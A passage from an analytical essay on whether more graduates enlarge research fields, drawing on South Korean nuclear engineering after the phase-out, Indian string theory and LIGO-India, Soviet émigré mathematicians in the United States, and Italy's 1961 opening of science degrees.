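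The table below gives yearly figures for graduates and jobs. Hiring figures for the state operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, come from Asia Economy and cover all occupations. The other columns come from the Korean Nuclear Society. "Specialists" are people with at least a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering who work in the industry.

| Year | Bachelor's graduates | Master's and doctoral graduates | Hired by the state operator | Specialists in the industry |
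|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 358 | 195 | – | 1,858 |
| 2015 | 344 | 200 | – | 2,019 |
| 2016 | 350 | 175 | – | 2,132 |
| 2017 | 390 | 230 | 599 | 2,341 |
| 2018 | 404 | 253 | 424 | 2,453 |
| 2019 | 366 | 224 | 413 | 2,551 |
| 2020 | 364 | 233 | 422 | 2,629 |
| 2021 | 439 | 208 | 418 | 3,012 |
| 2022 | 358 | 213 | 455 | 2,989 |
| 2023 | 378 | 242 | – | 3,158 |

The operator hired 29 per cent fewer people in 2018 than in 2017. The industry's workforce shrank much less, from 37,261 in 2017 to 35,104 in 2021, or about 1.5 per cent a year, according to the Korea Daily's *Korea struggles to find new workers for growing nuclear reactor industry*.

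A small change in the number of jobs can cause a much larger change in openings. Suppose an industry has 1,000 posts and 40 people leave each year. If it grows by 3 per cent a year, it has 70 openings, but if it shrinks by 1.5 per cent, it has only 25, almost two-thirds fewer. Students choosing a subject care about openings, so the number who enter a field can swing much more than the number who work in it.

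The number of specialists in the nuclear industry rose by 29 per cent between 2017 and 2021, as employers hired more people with nuclear degrees while cutting staff overall. They had plenty of candidates, since fewer than 15 per cent of bachelor's graduates in nuclear engineering went into the industry, compared with 40 to 50 per cent of those with higher degrees. Most of the specialists are engineers rather than researchers, but the number with doctorates also rose, from 420 to 501. A forecast based on the number of new students would have wrongly predicted a decline.

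The collapse in entry hardly shows in the graduate figures either. Many students who started a bachelor's degree in 2020 would not have finished by 2023, so the number of bachelor's graduates may still fall. The master's figures are harder to explain, because departments awarded 213 master's and doctoral degrees two years after only 106 students began a master's. Going by the society's trend line, about 64 of those were doctorates, which leaves roughly 150 master's degrees. Some students may have taken longer than two years, but the two sources probably also cover different sets of departments. The 42 per cent fall may therefore exaggerate the decline across the whole field.

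### After the reversal

In April 2022, Asia Economy's *Transition Team Officially Declares 'Nuclear Phase-Out Cancellation'* reported that the incoming president's transition team had declared the phase-out over. By then, 671 nuclear staff had left or retired from the state operator since 2017. The operator planned to hire 455 people in 2022, 9 per cent more than in 2021 but far fewer than in 2017. The industry's workforce had recovered to 36,107 by 2023.

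At KAIST, undergraduate numbers in nuclear engineering recovered only a little. The department had 31 undergraduates in October 2023 and 27 in March 2024, according to KAIST, still less than half the number in 2017. The university had 1,126 engineering undergraduates studying computing, 36 times the October figure for nuclear engineering. The nuclear department had 219 graduate students in 2024, by KAIST's count, so its research groups were doing much better than its undergraduate course.

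The recovery would be this slow if students judge a career by its job prospects over decades. A government can change its energy policy quickly, but a first-year student in 2022 had just seen that the next government might change it back. Industry insiders told the Korea Daily that the phase-out was the fundamental cause of a worker shortage, which came as the industry was winning contracts abroad. But the Korean Nuclear Society finds that 42 per cent of recent master's graduates and 49 per cent of recent doctoral graduates had no known job in 2022 and 2023. These figures probably overstate how many were out of work, because they include people whose status the departments couldn't confirm. Even so, they suggest that the industry lacked experienced staff, or people willing to accept the jobs on offer, more than it lacked graduates.

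### Fewer students and small departments

South Korea's age groups will soon shrink much further. According to projections cited by the Korean Nuclear Society, the number of potential university entrants will stay fairly steady until 2031 and then fall by about 39 per cent between 2032 and 2040. Another projection, by the Korea Development Institute, a state research institute, assumes that students will continue to prefer universities in the Seoul area and public universities elsewhere. It projects that if those universities fill 60 to 80 per cent of their places in 2040, private universities outside the Seoul area will fill only 13 to 36 per cent of theirs.

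Private universities outside the Seoul area produce 53 per cent of the country's bachelor's graduates in nuclear engineering. Three private universities have already cut back. Yeungnam University closed its nuclear major in 2018, Dankook University turned its nuclear department into a broader energy department in 2020, and Uiduk University stopped admitting students to its school of energy and electrical engineering in 2023. These changes came during or soon after the nuclear phase-out, so falling student numbers may not be the only reason.

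The society's scenarios for 2050 range from 302 to 884 nuclear graduates a year, compared with about 580 in 2035. It assumed that the number of bachelor's graduates would change by between −50 and +50 per cent over ten years, with master's and doctoral graduates following later. The range shows how much depends on future enrolment, but does not indicate which outcome is likely. The number of nuclear graduates has stayed near 600 a year even though the age groups reaching graduation have been shrinking since about 2020.

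Small departments are unlikely to shrink smoothly with the population, because a university can't run a fraction of a department. Suppose a department admits 20 students a year and its university closes any course with fewer than 15. If the age group shrinks by 39 per cent and the department keeps its share, it would admit 12 students. The university would then close the course, and the field would lose all 20 places instead of 8, and possibly the professors' posts. If demand for nuclear engineers later recovered, the university would have to hire new professors before it could train anyone. Large subjects such as mathematics have more protection because their departments also teach engineers and economists, but they too will need fewer teachers when there are fewer students.

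## India's string theorists and gravitational-wave researchers

India has about 100 million graduates but, unlike South Korea, employs very few of them in research. If having many graduates were enough to produce specialties, India would have plenty of specialists in almost every field. Two of its small fields, string theory and the study of gravitational waves, have become well known abroad. String theory needs almost no equipment, whereas gravitational-wave detectors are among the most expensive instruments in physics.

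### The Tata group

String theory treats elementary particles as vibrations of tiny extended objects instead of points. It began in the 1960s as a theory of the strong nuclear force, and in 1984 it became a serious candidate for a single theory of all forces, including gravity. A few theorists at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (TIFR) in Mumbai had just started working on strings. *A Brief History of a Science Initiative in India* (Wadia, 2023), written by one of them, describes how they built a group.

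They first trained students and postdoctoral researchers. Members of the first batch went on to temporary posts at Stanford, Princeton, Brown and Harvard, and the institute hired two of the earliest students, Avinash Dhar and Gautam Mandal, as faculty. Sunil Mukhi had also joined by then. Wadia next looked for Indians working in the United States. He recruited Sumit Das and Ashoke Sen from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, and later Sandip Trivedi and Atish Dabholkar, whom he had approached while visiting Princeton in 1990–91. When the institute had no money for travel, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Italy paid for the group's visits abroad.

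The institute's director, Virendra Singh, also supported the subject, and in the early 1990s the head of theoretical physics set up a separate unit for string theory and mathematical physics. Wadia writes in *Glimpses of Theoretical Physics at TIFR* that this unit enabled the group to grow.

By the end of the 1990s the group had eight members, by Wadia's count. He included Sen, although India TV reports that Sen had moved to Allahabad in 1995, to what is now the Harish-Chandra Research Institute. Rajesh Gopakumar joined Sen there in 2001, after a doctorate at Princeton and a postdoctoral position at Harvard. Mukhi left Tata in 2012 for a new science institute in Pune, where he chaired the physics department, according to his curriculum vitae (2025). Wadia became founding director of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bangalore, a branch of the Tata Institute, and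 Dhar, Gopakumar and Sen later moved there too.

### Counting the string theorists

Nobody seems to have counted India's string theorists regularly, but a few figures exist from around 2000 and from 2025. The earlier two come from TIFR's *Information for the general public and the press*, by the organisers of Strings 2001, a world conference held in Mumbai, and from ICTP's report on the conference, *Indian Strings* (2001). The later ones come from IIT Madras' directory, *Indian String Theorists*, and from *Researchers Who Return to India Nurture Talent*, an article by Mahajan (2025), a string theorist at ICTS.

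| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Physicists in India doing research in string theory | over 40 |
| January 2001 | Indian scientists at Strings 2001 | 100 |
| July 2025 | String theorists with permanent posts in India | at least 64 |
| December 2025 | Expected participants at the annual Indian Strings Meeting, including senior students | about 200 |

String theory in India must have grown very fast at first. The Tata group's 1984 paper on strings had three authors, and in 2000 over 40 people in India were working on the subject. The number of graduates could not plausibly have grown fast enough to explain that, but the contact model predicts such growth in a young field, whatever the size of its pool.

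Growth since 2000 has been much slower. The count rose 1.6-fold, from 40 to 64, while the number of Indian researchers in all fields rose about 2.4-fold between 1996 and 2020. That gives an elasticity with respect to researchers of about 0.5, which is probably too low because 64 is a minimum and the earlier figure may include people without permanent posts. The elasticity would be 1 if there were 96 permanent posts in 2025. The conference figures give about 0.8, though the two meetings were quite different. String theory may therefore have grown about as fast as Indian research as a whole since 2000, or somewhat more slowly.

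Even if the true number is 100, only about one Indian graduate in a million has a permanent post in string theory.

### India's share of the world's papers

Mele, Dallman and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Publishing Landscape in High-Energy Physics*, calculated each country's share of particle physics papers. They used fractional counts of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2005 and later published in journals. The server's category for string theory also includes other work on quantum fields.

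| Share of world papers, 2005 | India | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| String, conformal and field theory | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Phenomenology (theory that makes predictions for experiments) | 2.7% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Lattice field theory (large computer simulations) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Experimental particle physics | 0.4% | 6.4% | 1.1% |

India's 3.0 per cent amounts to about 67 papers. In 2002–06, India published 3.7 per cent of the world's physics papers and 2.6 per cent of papers in all fields, according to Thomson Reuters data reposted in *Science in: India, 2002-06* (2009). India's share of string theory papers was therefore slightly smaller than its share of physics papers. Thomson Reuters normally didn't use fractional counting, as Times Higher Education explains. Fractional counting would lower the physics figure somewhat and bring the two shares closer together,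 but it wouldn't make string theory an Indian speciality by volume.

Mahajan argues that string theorists working in India have contributed more than those in any country except the United States, but India came tenth by number of papers in 2005. He is judging the importance of the work rather than its volume, and he has some outside support. The reviewers in TIFR's *Review of Department of Theoretical Physics* ranked the Tata string group in the top ten by American standards, and Sen won one of the first Breakthrough Prizes, worth US$3 million, in 2012. But a few outstanding people can make a field famous, so its reputation is a poor guide to how many people work in it.

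Figures for later years cover particle physics as a whole. India's share was 2.6 per cent in 2005. It rose to 5.0 per cent by 2017–18 and 6.1 per cent by 2022–23, according to SCOAP3's *Quantitative Analysis of the Geographical Distribution of High-Energy Physics Publications in 2022-2023* (2025), which covers eleven leading journals. India's share of papers in all fields also rose, from 2.6 per cent to roughly 6 or 7 per cent by 2023 on NCSES's counts. India's share of particle physics therefore seems to have kept pace with its share of all research for almost two decades. The sources use different sets of journals, so the match may be partly coincidence, but this is one of the better pieces of evidence for a steady field share.

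Indian research output has grown much faster than student numbers, so we can't conclude that the field grew in proportion to graduates. As in nanoscience, a comparison with South Korea suggests that the number of graduates matters little. *Theoretical High Energy Physics in Latin America from 1990 to 2012* (Urrutia Sánchez, Prado and Bietenholz, 2017) counts theoretical papers with fewer than 20 authors in 14 specialised journals. India published 6,570 and South Korea 3,491, a ratio of 1.9. The two countries' total research output was about equal, so India put a larger share of its research effort into this kind of theory, but its lead in these papers was far smaller than its lead in graduates.

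### Cheap equipment and good teachers

The usual explanation for India's success in string theory is that the field is cheap. It needs salaries, travel money and some computing, but no laboratory. In 2003 the Harvard string theorist Andrew Strominger said that the Tata group had "the highest intellectual output per dollar of any such group in the world". CERN Courier's *Endowment reward for string theorists* (2003) reports that he had just helped to arrange a US$100,000 travel fund for the group, so he was not a neutral judge.

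The 2005 shares fit this explanation well. India did best in the category that needs the least equipment, less well in lattice theory, which needs powerful computers, and very badly in experiments. Low cost can explain why Indian physicists chose theory over experiment, but not why a country with so many graduates has so few string theorists, since a field that costs little should be the easiest to expand.

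Good teachers are a second explanation, and they clearly mattered at the start. The relativist Amal Kumar Raychaudhuri taught Sen, according to the magazine Shaastra, and the Tata group produced some of its own successors. Shiraz Minwalla came to Tata from Harvard in 2004. Two physicists who worked with him at Tata on the link between gravity and fluids, R. Loganayagam and Sayantani Bhattacharyya, now have permanent posts at other Indian institutes.

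But the Tata group hasn't grown. ICTP listed seven members in 2001, and the IIT Madras directory lists five in 2025, which is close to Kenna and Berche's critical mass for theoretical physics. In 2006 a review committee recommended that the department expand into new areas. Later reviewers called this unrealistic because any group at the Mumbai site is short of space and students. Nobody doubted the teachers' quality, so something else must have limited the group's size.

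### Posts and the new institutes

The remaining possible limit is the number of permanent posts. Mahajan writes that every advertised faculty job in string theory now attracts several outstanding applicants. String theory in India therefore looks like the contact model with a cap on posts, in which extra graduates add applicants without enlarging the field.

Most of the growth since 2000 seems to have come from new places to work. From 2006 the government founded the Indian Institutes of Science Education and Research (IISERs), a similar national institute in Bhubaneswar called NISER, and several new Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). ICTS followed in 2007. Of the 64 string theorists, 23 work at six of these institutions:

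- ICTS, Bangalore: 7
- NISER, Bhubaneswar: 6
- IISER Bhopal: 3
- IIT Indore: 3
- IIT Bhubaneswar: 2
- IIT Ropar: 2

The other 41 work at older institutions, and the whole country had about that many string theorists in 2000. The comparison is rough because the directory may miss people at old and new institutions alike, four of the seven at ICTS moved there from Tata or Allahabad, and the 23 include an emeritus professor and an adjunct. Still, it suggests that without the new institutes the field might have grown little, if at all.

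There seems to be no study of whether these institutes widened the range of fields studied in India, though they clearly spread string theory to more cities. At ICTS, which has no departments, researchers also work on turbulence, the monsoon, physical biology, mathematics and computer science, but Indian scientists had already worked on most of these subjects elsewhere. Some of the broadening of Indian research that Finocchi and colleagues found may also have happened before 2006.

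Wadia's account of ICTS gives a reason to expect new institutes to favour existing fields. He describes hiring as one of the hardest tasks, because the areas an institute can develop depend on who is available and willing to join. The Tata Institute's council approved the centre in 2007, but the first faculty members he lists date from 2012, and the centre moved to its own campus only in 2015. A new institute that offers posts in a subject nobody in India works on has to find someone abroad to fill them.

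### Gravitational waves, from Pune to LIGO-India

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, produced by events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO first detected one in 2015, using laser beams to measure tiny changes in distance. In India, Sanjeev Dhurandhar, whose group was at the Inter-University Centre for Astronomy and Astrophysics (IUCAA) in Pune, had been working since the late 1980s on ways to find such signals in noisy data. Bala Iyer, in Bangalore, calculated what the signals should look like. Like string theory, this work needed mathematics and computers but no detector.

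In 2009 Indian researchers formed a consortium, IndIGO, to bring these groups together with experimentalists and to bid for a role in a large detector project. LIGO had the components for a third detector and wanted to place it far from the other two, since widely separated detectors can locate a source more precisely. Australia was the first choice but declined in 2011 because it couldn't commit the money. India's cabinet approved LIGO-India in principle in February 2016, six days after LIGO announced its discovery of gravitational waves. Final approval came in April 2023. The New Indian Express reports that construction has begun and that the builders expect to finish by 2030.

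A research community therefore existed before the project began. Parameswaran Ajith, who joined ICTS in 2013, and his collaborators developed one of the tests that LIGO used to check whether its first signal agreed with Einstein's theory. India could hardly have made a credible bid without people like him. But Australia had experienced researchers too, and it didn't get the detector. India's bid also depended on its location, American hardware and a government willing to pay.

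The project is now creating a second community of people who can build and run the instrument. According to Souradeep's *LIGO-India* (2019), the American side provides the designs and the main components, worth US$80 million. India provides the site and 8 kilometres of vacuum system, and has to "build up the team" that will construct and operate the observatory. So India didn't yet have that team three years after the cabinet's first approval.

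India's gravitational-wave field can grow without more graduates, because many of its members will probably come from neighbouring fields. *LIGO-India Instrument Science White Paper 2024* (Raja, Doravari and colleagues, 2024) lists four Indian institutions behind the project: IUCAA, an institute for plasma research, a centre for accelerators and lasers, and the atomic energy department's construction directorate. There is also a LIGO-India Scientific Collaboration, which Pai presented at a symposium in March 2026 (*LIGO-India Scientific Collaboration*, 2026).

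Yearly membership figures for IndIGO would show how much the field grew before and after 2016, but they are hard to find, so it isn't possible to calculate an elasticity. For scale, the Astronomical Society of India (2024) has about a thousand members across all branches of astronomy, equal to roughly 0.3 per cent of the country's researchers. Gravitational-wave research is presumably a good deal smaller.

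### A field with a head start that stayed small

Experimental particle physics in India had nearly all the advantages of string theory, and had them earlier. Homi Bhabha, who founded the Tata Institute in the 1940s, was a leading expert on cosmic rays and built a strong group to study them. In 1965 a team from Tata, Osaka and Durham working deep in the Kolar gold mines discovered neutrinos produced in the atmosphere, narrowly ahead of an American group. The Office of the Principal Scientific Advisor's *Mega Science Vision-2035 High Energy Physics* (2025), a plan that Indian particle physicists wrote for the government, describes this history. Yet in 2005 India's share of the world's papers in experimental particle physics was less than a seventh of its share in string theory.

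The field depended on facilities that India lost or never built. The gold mines closed in 1992, which ended the experiments there. By then, most Indian experimenters worked on projects abroad, especially at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Archana Sharma, a physicist at CERN, told Physics World that India has no accelerator that can reach even 1 GeV, a tiny fraction of the energy of CERN's collisions. Physicists have planned a large underground laboratory, the India-based Neutrino Observatory, and a small prototype of its detector is collecting data in Madurai. But the project has stalled indefinitely because it has no suitable site.

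The 2005 figure may be unusually low, because several Indian groups were then helping to build an experiment for CERN's new collider, which was not yet running. India became an associate member of CERN in 2016, so its share may well have risen since. But the contrast with string theory is too large for one low year to explain, and both fields drew on the same physics graduates. A founding group was enough to start string theory, which needs only offices and salaries, but not to keep experimental physics growing after its facilities had gone.

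The Indian particle physicists who wrote the plan don't think they are short of people either. They argue that more funding would let the country's many young scientists take leading roles. They were asking for money, but if they had lacked recruits, they would probably have asked for scholarships first.

### Training people who leave

Emigration could also keep Indian fields small. Many Indians stay in the United States after earning a doctorate there, so India may have trained many more specialists than it employs. The loss is hard to measure because there seems to be no count of Indian string theorists abroad.

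In string theory, though, many of the founders in India were emigrants who came back. Das, Sen, Trivedi and Dabholkar were all working in the United States when Wadia approached them. Mahajan returned in 2024 after 16 years abroad. The latest list of moves in the IIT Madras directory shows four people joining Indian institutions and one leaving for Chile. These numbers are small and leave out everyone who never got a permanent post in India. But when several excellent candidates apply for each job, most of them have to go elsewhere. Emigration is then mainly a result of the shortage of posts, and persuading more people to return would only increase competition for the same jobs.

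Losing senior people may do more harm, because only they can start new groups. The physicist David Gross, who chairs ICTS's advisory board, said in The Hindu's *Physics is always a gamble* that India has an enormous shortage of scientific leaders. He blamed this partly on rules that force researchers to retire at 60, or 65 at some institutes. In the contact model, such rules raise the exit rate and remove the people best placed to recruit others.

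Researchers may also be emigrating later in their training. HEPI's *The changing geography of research* (2025) observes that as low- and middle-income countries train more doctoral students at home, fewer students need to go abroad, but more researchers leave after their doctorates. If India's growing number of doctoral students can't find posts at home, India will pay for more of its emigrants' training than it did when they left as students.

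## Two sudden increases in supply

Several things usually changed at once in China, South Korea and India, so it is hard to isolate what extra graduates contributed to a field. This is easier with a supply shock, a sudden rise in the number of trained people that is not caused by demand for their work. Economists have studied two such shocks in mathematics and science. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. Thirty years earlier, Italy had opened university science degrees to students from technical schools, and the number of new science students tripled in eight years.

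If the supply of qualified people determines a field's size, the field should grow when newcomers arrive. If the number of jobs determines it, newcomers can enter only by taking jobs that other people would have had, which economists call crowding out.

### Soviet and American specialities

Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West for most of the twentieth century. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* accused Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. His colleagues then began to publish almost entirely in Russian. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared the Soviet and American workforces, which had developed separately. They counted 12,224 Soviet and 29,392 American mathematicians who published at least one paper between 1970 and 1989.

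American mathematicians published about three times as many papers in total as Soviet mathematicians. If both countries had divided their work among fields in the same way, every field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for each American one. In 1984–89 the ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics. Integral equations therefore had about four times as large a share of Soviet mathematics as of American mathematics. Statistics had less than a fifth as large a share, so scaling American statistics down to the size of Soviet mathematics would have predicted more than five times as many Soviet statistics papers as there were.

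Some fields made up a similar share of papers in both countries. Quantum theory came third in each, with 6.8 per cent of Soviet papers and 5.9 per cent of American ones. But the two largest Soviet fields were partial and ordinary differential equations, and the two largest American fields were statistics and operations research.

Borjas and Doran think the main cause was history, particularly where a few gifted people happened to work. In the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov made important discoveries in probability and founded a school at Moscow State University that attracted some of the best young mathematicians for the next four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, started the field of symplectic topology. The Soviet Union was still strong in their subjects in the 1980s. John Milnor and Raoul Bott had a similar influence on the American study of manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension), and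 Soviet mathematicians never built up a comparable body of work. A panel reported in 1961 that the Soviet Union was weaker in algebraic geometry than in any other part of mathematics, and it was still weak in that field in the 1980s.

Money seems to have mattered less, though limited Soviet funding for fields that needed equipment helps to explain why computer science was small. Statistics needs little equipment, so politics is a more likely reason for its small size. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who had contacts with Soviet colleagues from 1964, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data.

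This explanation is plausible, but Borjas and Doran started from large fields and looked for their founders. They didn't check how many equally gifted people founded no school. Their comparison also covers a single period, so it can't rule out proportional growth from different starting shares. But it shows that one country's field shares can be a very poor guide to another's, even when both countries have thousands of mathematicians.

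### American mathematicians after 1992

Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians hadn't chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. When the émigrés arrived, some Americans had many new rivals and others had almost none.

The 336 émigrés who settled in the United States had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. They soon accounted for about 12 per cent of papers by established mathematicians in the ten most Soviet fields, but less than 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

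Borjas and Doran measured how far each American's earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics. One of their three measures is

*D* = 1 − ½ Σ |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|

where *a*ⱼ is the share of the mathematician's papers in field *j*, *s*ⱼ is that field's share of Soviet papers, and the sum runs over 63 fields. *D* is 0 if the two have no field in common and 1 if their shares are identical. Suppose a mathematician wrote 60 per cent of her papers on differential equations and 40 per cent on statistics, and the Soviet shares were 20 and 2 per cent. Her *D* would be 0.22.

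They then estimated how each person's output changed:

papers per year = personal level + year effect + experience effect + *θ* × *T* × overlap

*T* is 0 before 1992 and 1 from 1992 on. The personal level removes lasting differences in talent, and the year effect removes anything that affected all American mathematicians equally. A negative *θ* means that those with Soviet-like interests did worse relative to the others after the émigrés arrived.

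*θ* was negative for all three measures of overlap. When Borjas and Doran used a simple correlation instead of *D*, a mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet ones perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated to them. That adds up to 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average American's output. But hardly anyone had a perfect match, and among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest correlation was 0.63. A more informative figure comes from the quarter with the most Soviet-like interests, who published about a fifth fewer papers in 1992–99 than expected from their earlier careers. The result also held when Borjas and Doran let every field follow its own trend, so a decline in particular fields is unlikely to explain it.

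The most affected quarter also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth of their year by citations. Those who coauthored papers with an émigré had no such decline, although the émigrés may have chosen strong partners.

Some mathematicians stopped publishing altogether. A perfect overlap raised the chance of this in any given year by about half, and tripled it for those who had been publishing for less than ten years. For mathematicians with longer careers, the effect was smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of those who stopped may have kept teaching posts, so these figures measure departures from active research rather than job losses.

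Others moved to a different institution, and a perfect overlap raised the chance of this by 17 percentage points. Mathematicians whose institution later hired an émigré were 5 percentage points more likely to move, and those who did went to places that published 91 per cent fewer papers. The 91 per cent figure probably exaggerates the harm, because Borjas and Doran didn't adjust for the size of the institution people left. Elite institutions hired many of the émigrés, and anyone who leaves an elite institution is likely to end up somewhere smaller.

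### Few new posts and little extra output

American universities created few posts for the newcomers. Departments that award mathematics doctorates had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, a rise of 2.3 per cent. In the 82 highest-ranked departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university research in mathematics declined slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused. The number of posts in American mathematics was therefore nearly fixed, much as it is under the cap in the contact model.

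New doctorate holders immediately faced competition for jobs, and their unemployment rate reached 12 per cent in 1991. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired staff in 1991–92. The American Mathematical Society named recent immigrants as a leading cause of the unemployment.

The staff figures are the study's most direct evidence on headcount, but they can't show whether the émigrés displaced anyone. The 336 émigrés amounted to 1.5 per cent of the Americans active in the late 1980s, so even if the field had absorbed all of them, the total would hardly have changed. The figures are more useful for measuring how slowly posts grew. If the American educated workforce grew by 2 per cent a year, for example, the workforce elasticity of these posts was about 0.3.

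The number of people in individual fields changed more. Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans moved out of the fields that received many émigrés, and in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014) that new American mathematicians avoided Soviet-style topics in their dissertations. A field could therefore gain émigrés while losing Americans, so its headcount must have grown by less than the number of arrivals.

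To see whether total output grew, Borjas and Doran used careers before 1992 to predict how many papers established Americans would have published in 1992–99 without the influx.

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (a quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Americans with least overlap (a quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
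| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | −2% |

The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that the Americans no longer wrote, leaving a gap of 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. But the group that the émigrés should have affected least published 39 per cent more than predicted, so the prediction is only a rough guide. In a second estimate, for 1992–2008, Americans wrote only 149 fewer papers a year, while émigrés wrote about 430. On this estimate, the total was 4 per cent above the prediction, also within the margin of error. Crowding out may therefore have been only partial in the long run.

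These totals leave out everyone who began publishing after 1989, apart from the émigrés' own work. They measure only the output of an existing group, so the whole field could have grown or shrunk without changing them.

Output can also fall without competition for posts. India received only eight émigrés, yet the output of Indian mathematicians with Soviet-like interests fell by nearly as many papers as that of their American counterparts. Mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union could now compete for space in the same international journals. In Israel, where the 122 émigrés equalled 12 per cent of the existing mathematicians, the estimated loss was smaller than in India and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived and where local mathematicians published more in international journals,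 but ten countries is a small sample for separating two causes.

### Italy opens its science degrees

Until 1961, only graduates of Italy's academic high schools could take university degrees in science or engineering. They made up 31 per cent of all high-school graduates. A law passed that July admitted graduates of industrial technical schools, who had studied applied science but had been unable to continue it at university. Universities limited their numbers until 1964 and then had to admit them freely.

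In *The Indirect Effects of Educational Expansions*, Bianchi (2016) reports that the number of new science and engineering students rose from 12,222 in 1960 to 16,643 in 1964 and 38,627 in 1968. Enrolment also doubled in subjects that remained closed to these students, so part of the increase would have happened anyway. The reform was also partly a response to demand, because the government wanted more scientists for a booming economy, though Bianchi argues that its exact timing depended on politics.

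The universities didn't hire enough teachers to keep up. After the limits ended, the average science course had 39 more students per teacher than before. Students from academic schools, who could have enrolled under the old rules, got lower grades in the most crowded courses and in courses that technical schools had not prepared their classmates for. In the average course, crowding lowered their grades by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The reform may also have led some academic-school students to choose other subjects.

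### Who became an inventor

Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, followed 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973. They matched school and university records with employment histories and patents, and found 869 people who had developed at least one patent.

Industrial students who finished school before 1961 can't be the only comparison, because technology and the economy also changed. Bianchi and Giorcelli compared the change among industrial students with the change among academic students, whose access to science degrees stayed the same. From 1965, the share of industrial students who earned a science degree rose by about 17 percentage points relative to academic students. The table gives the change in industrial students' chance of becoming an inventor, measured the same way.

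| Year of finishing high school | All industrial students | Top quarter in the final exam | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1965–68 | +0.4 | −3.2 | +1.2 |
| 1969–73 | −1.1 | −4.0 | −0.3 |

Far more industrial students earned science degrees, but the share who became inventors stayed about the same and then fell. It fell most among the best students, from 7.4 per cent before the reform to about half that after 1965.

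Bianchi and Giorcelli explain this by the jobs that a degree made available. Many of the best students, who would previously have worked for manufacturers, could now become self-employed engineers or civil servants. Only 0.6 per cent of self-employed engineers patented anything, compared with 1.6 per cent of private employees. Weaker students mostly stayed in industry, where a degree helped them get management and other senior jobs, in which inventors were more common. But their gain disappears when they are compared with graduates of commercial schools, so it is less certain than the fall among the best students.

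The loss to technology may have been small. Among the best industrial students who earned science degrees, the chance of holding an American patent didn't fall significantly. An American patent cost Italians more than an Italian one, so the lost inventions were probably less valuable.

The reform had a clearer effect on what people invented. Among inventors from industrial schools, the chance of having a patent in medicine, chemistry or information technology rose relative to academic students, by 26 percentage points for those who left school in 1965–68 and by 21 points for those who left in 1969–73. Before the reform, that chance was 37 per cent. Inventors with the new degrees patented less in mechanics and industrial processes. These estimates rely on only 818 inventors, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the direction fits the subjects the reform had opened to them. Training can therefore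 increase the number of inventors in particular fields even when the total number of inventors doesn't rise.

This study counts inventors, so it measures headcount more directly than a count of papers does. But someone with one patent in a lifetime isn't necessarily a researcher. Employment in university research is a closer measure. After the reform, it rose only slightly among the best industrial students, and by less than among the best academic students. In Milan, opening science degrees to technical-school graduates brought few of them into academic research.

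Competition for jobs seems to have been a smaller problem in Italy than in American mathematics. Bianchi found that the extra income associated with a science degree shrank for academic students who left school in 1965–68. He estimates that three-quarters of this drop could be explained by students learning less, which leaves at most a quarter for competition. Italian industry was growing and could employ many of the new graduates, though often outside research.

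### When newcomers attract more people

An earlier wave of émigrés, Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, had a very different effect. In *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to a 2014 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States*.

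Because the émigrés might have gone into fields that were already growing or declining, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* reports that this estimate implies a rise of 71 per cent, or 170 extra patents per year in each patent class. The émigrés may therefore have entered fields with relatively poor prospects, which would make the first estimate of 31 per cent too low.

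The increase came from new people entering the émigrés' fields, so headcount grew too. Established inventors didn't become more productive. In the contact model, the émigrés raised the recruitment rate, as a founding group does. Some of the recruits probably came from other branches of chemistry, so the number of American chemists may have grown less than these fields did.

The results differ from Borjas and Doran's partly because the studies counted different people. Borjas and Doran's totals for mathematics exclude Americans who entered the field later, while new entrants account for the gain in chemistry. But new mathematicians avoided Soviet-style topics, so including them probably wouldn't have produced a similar gain.

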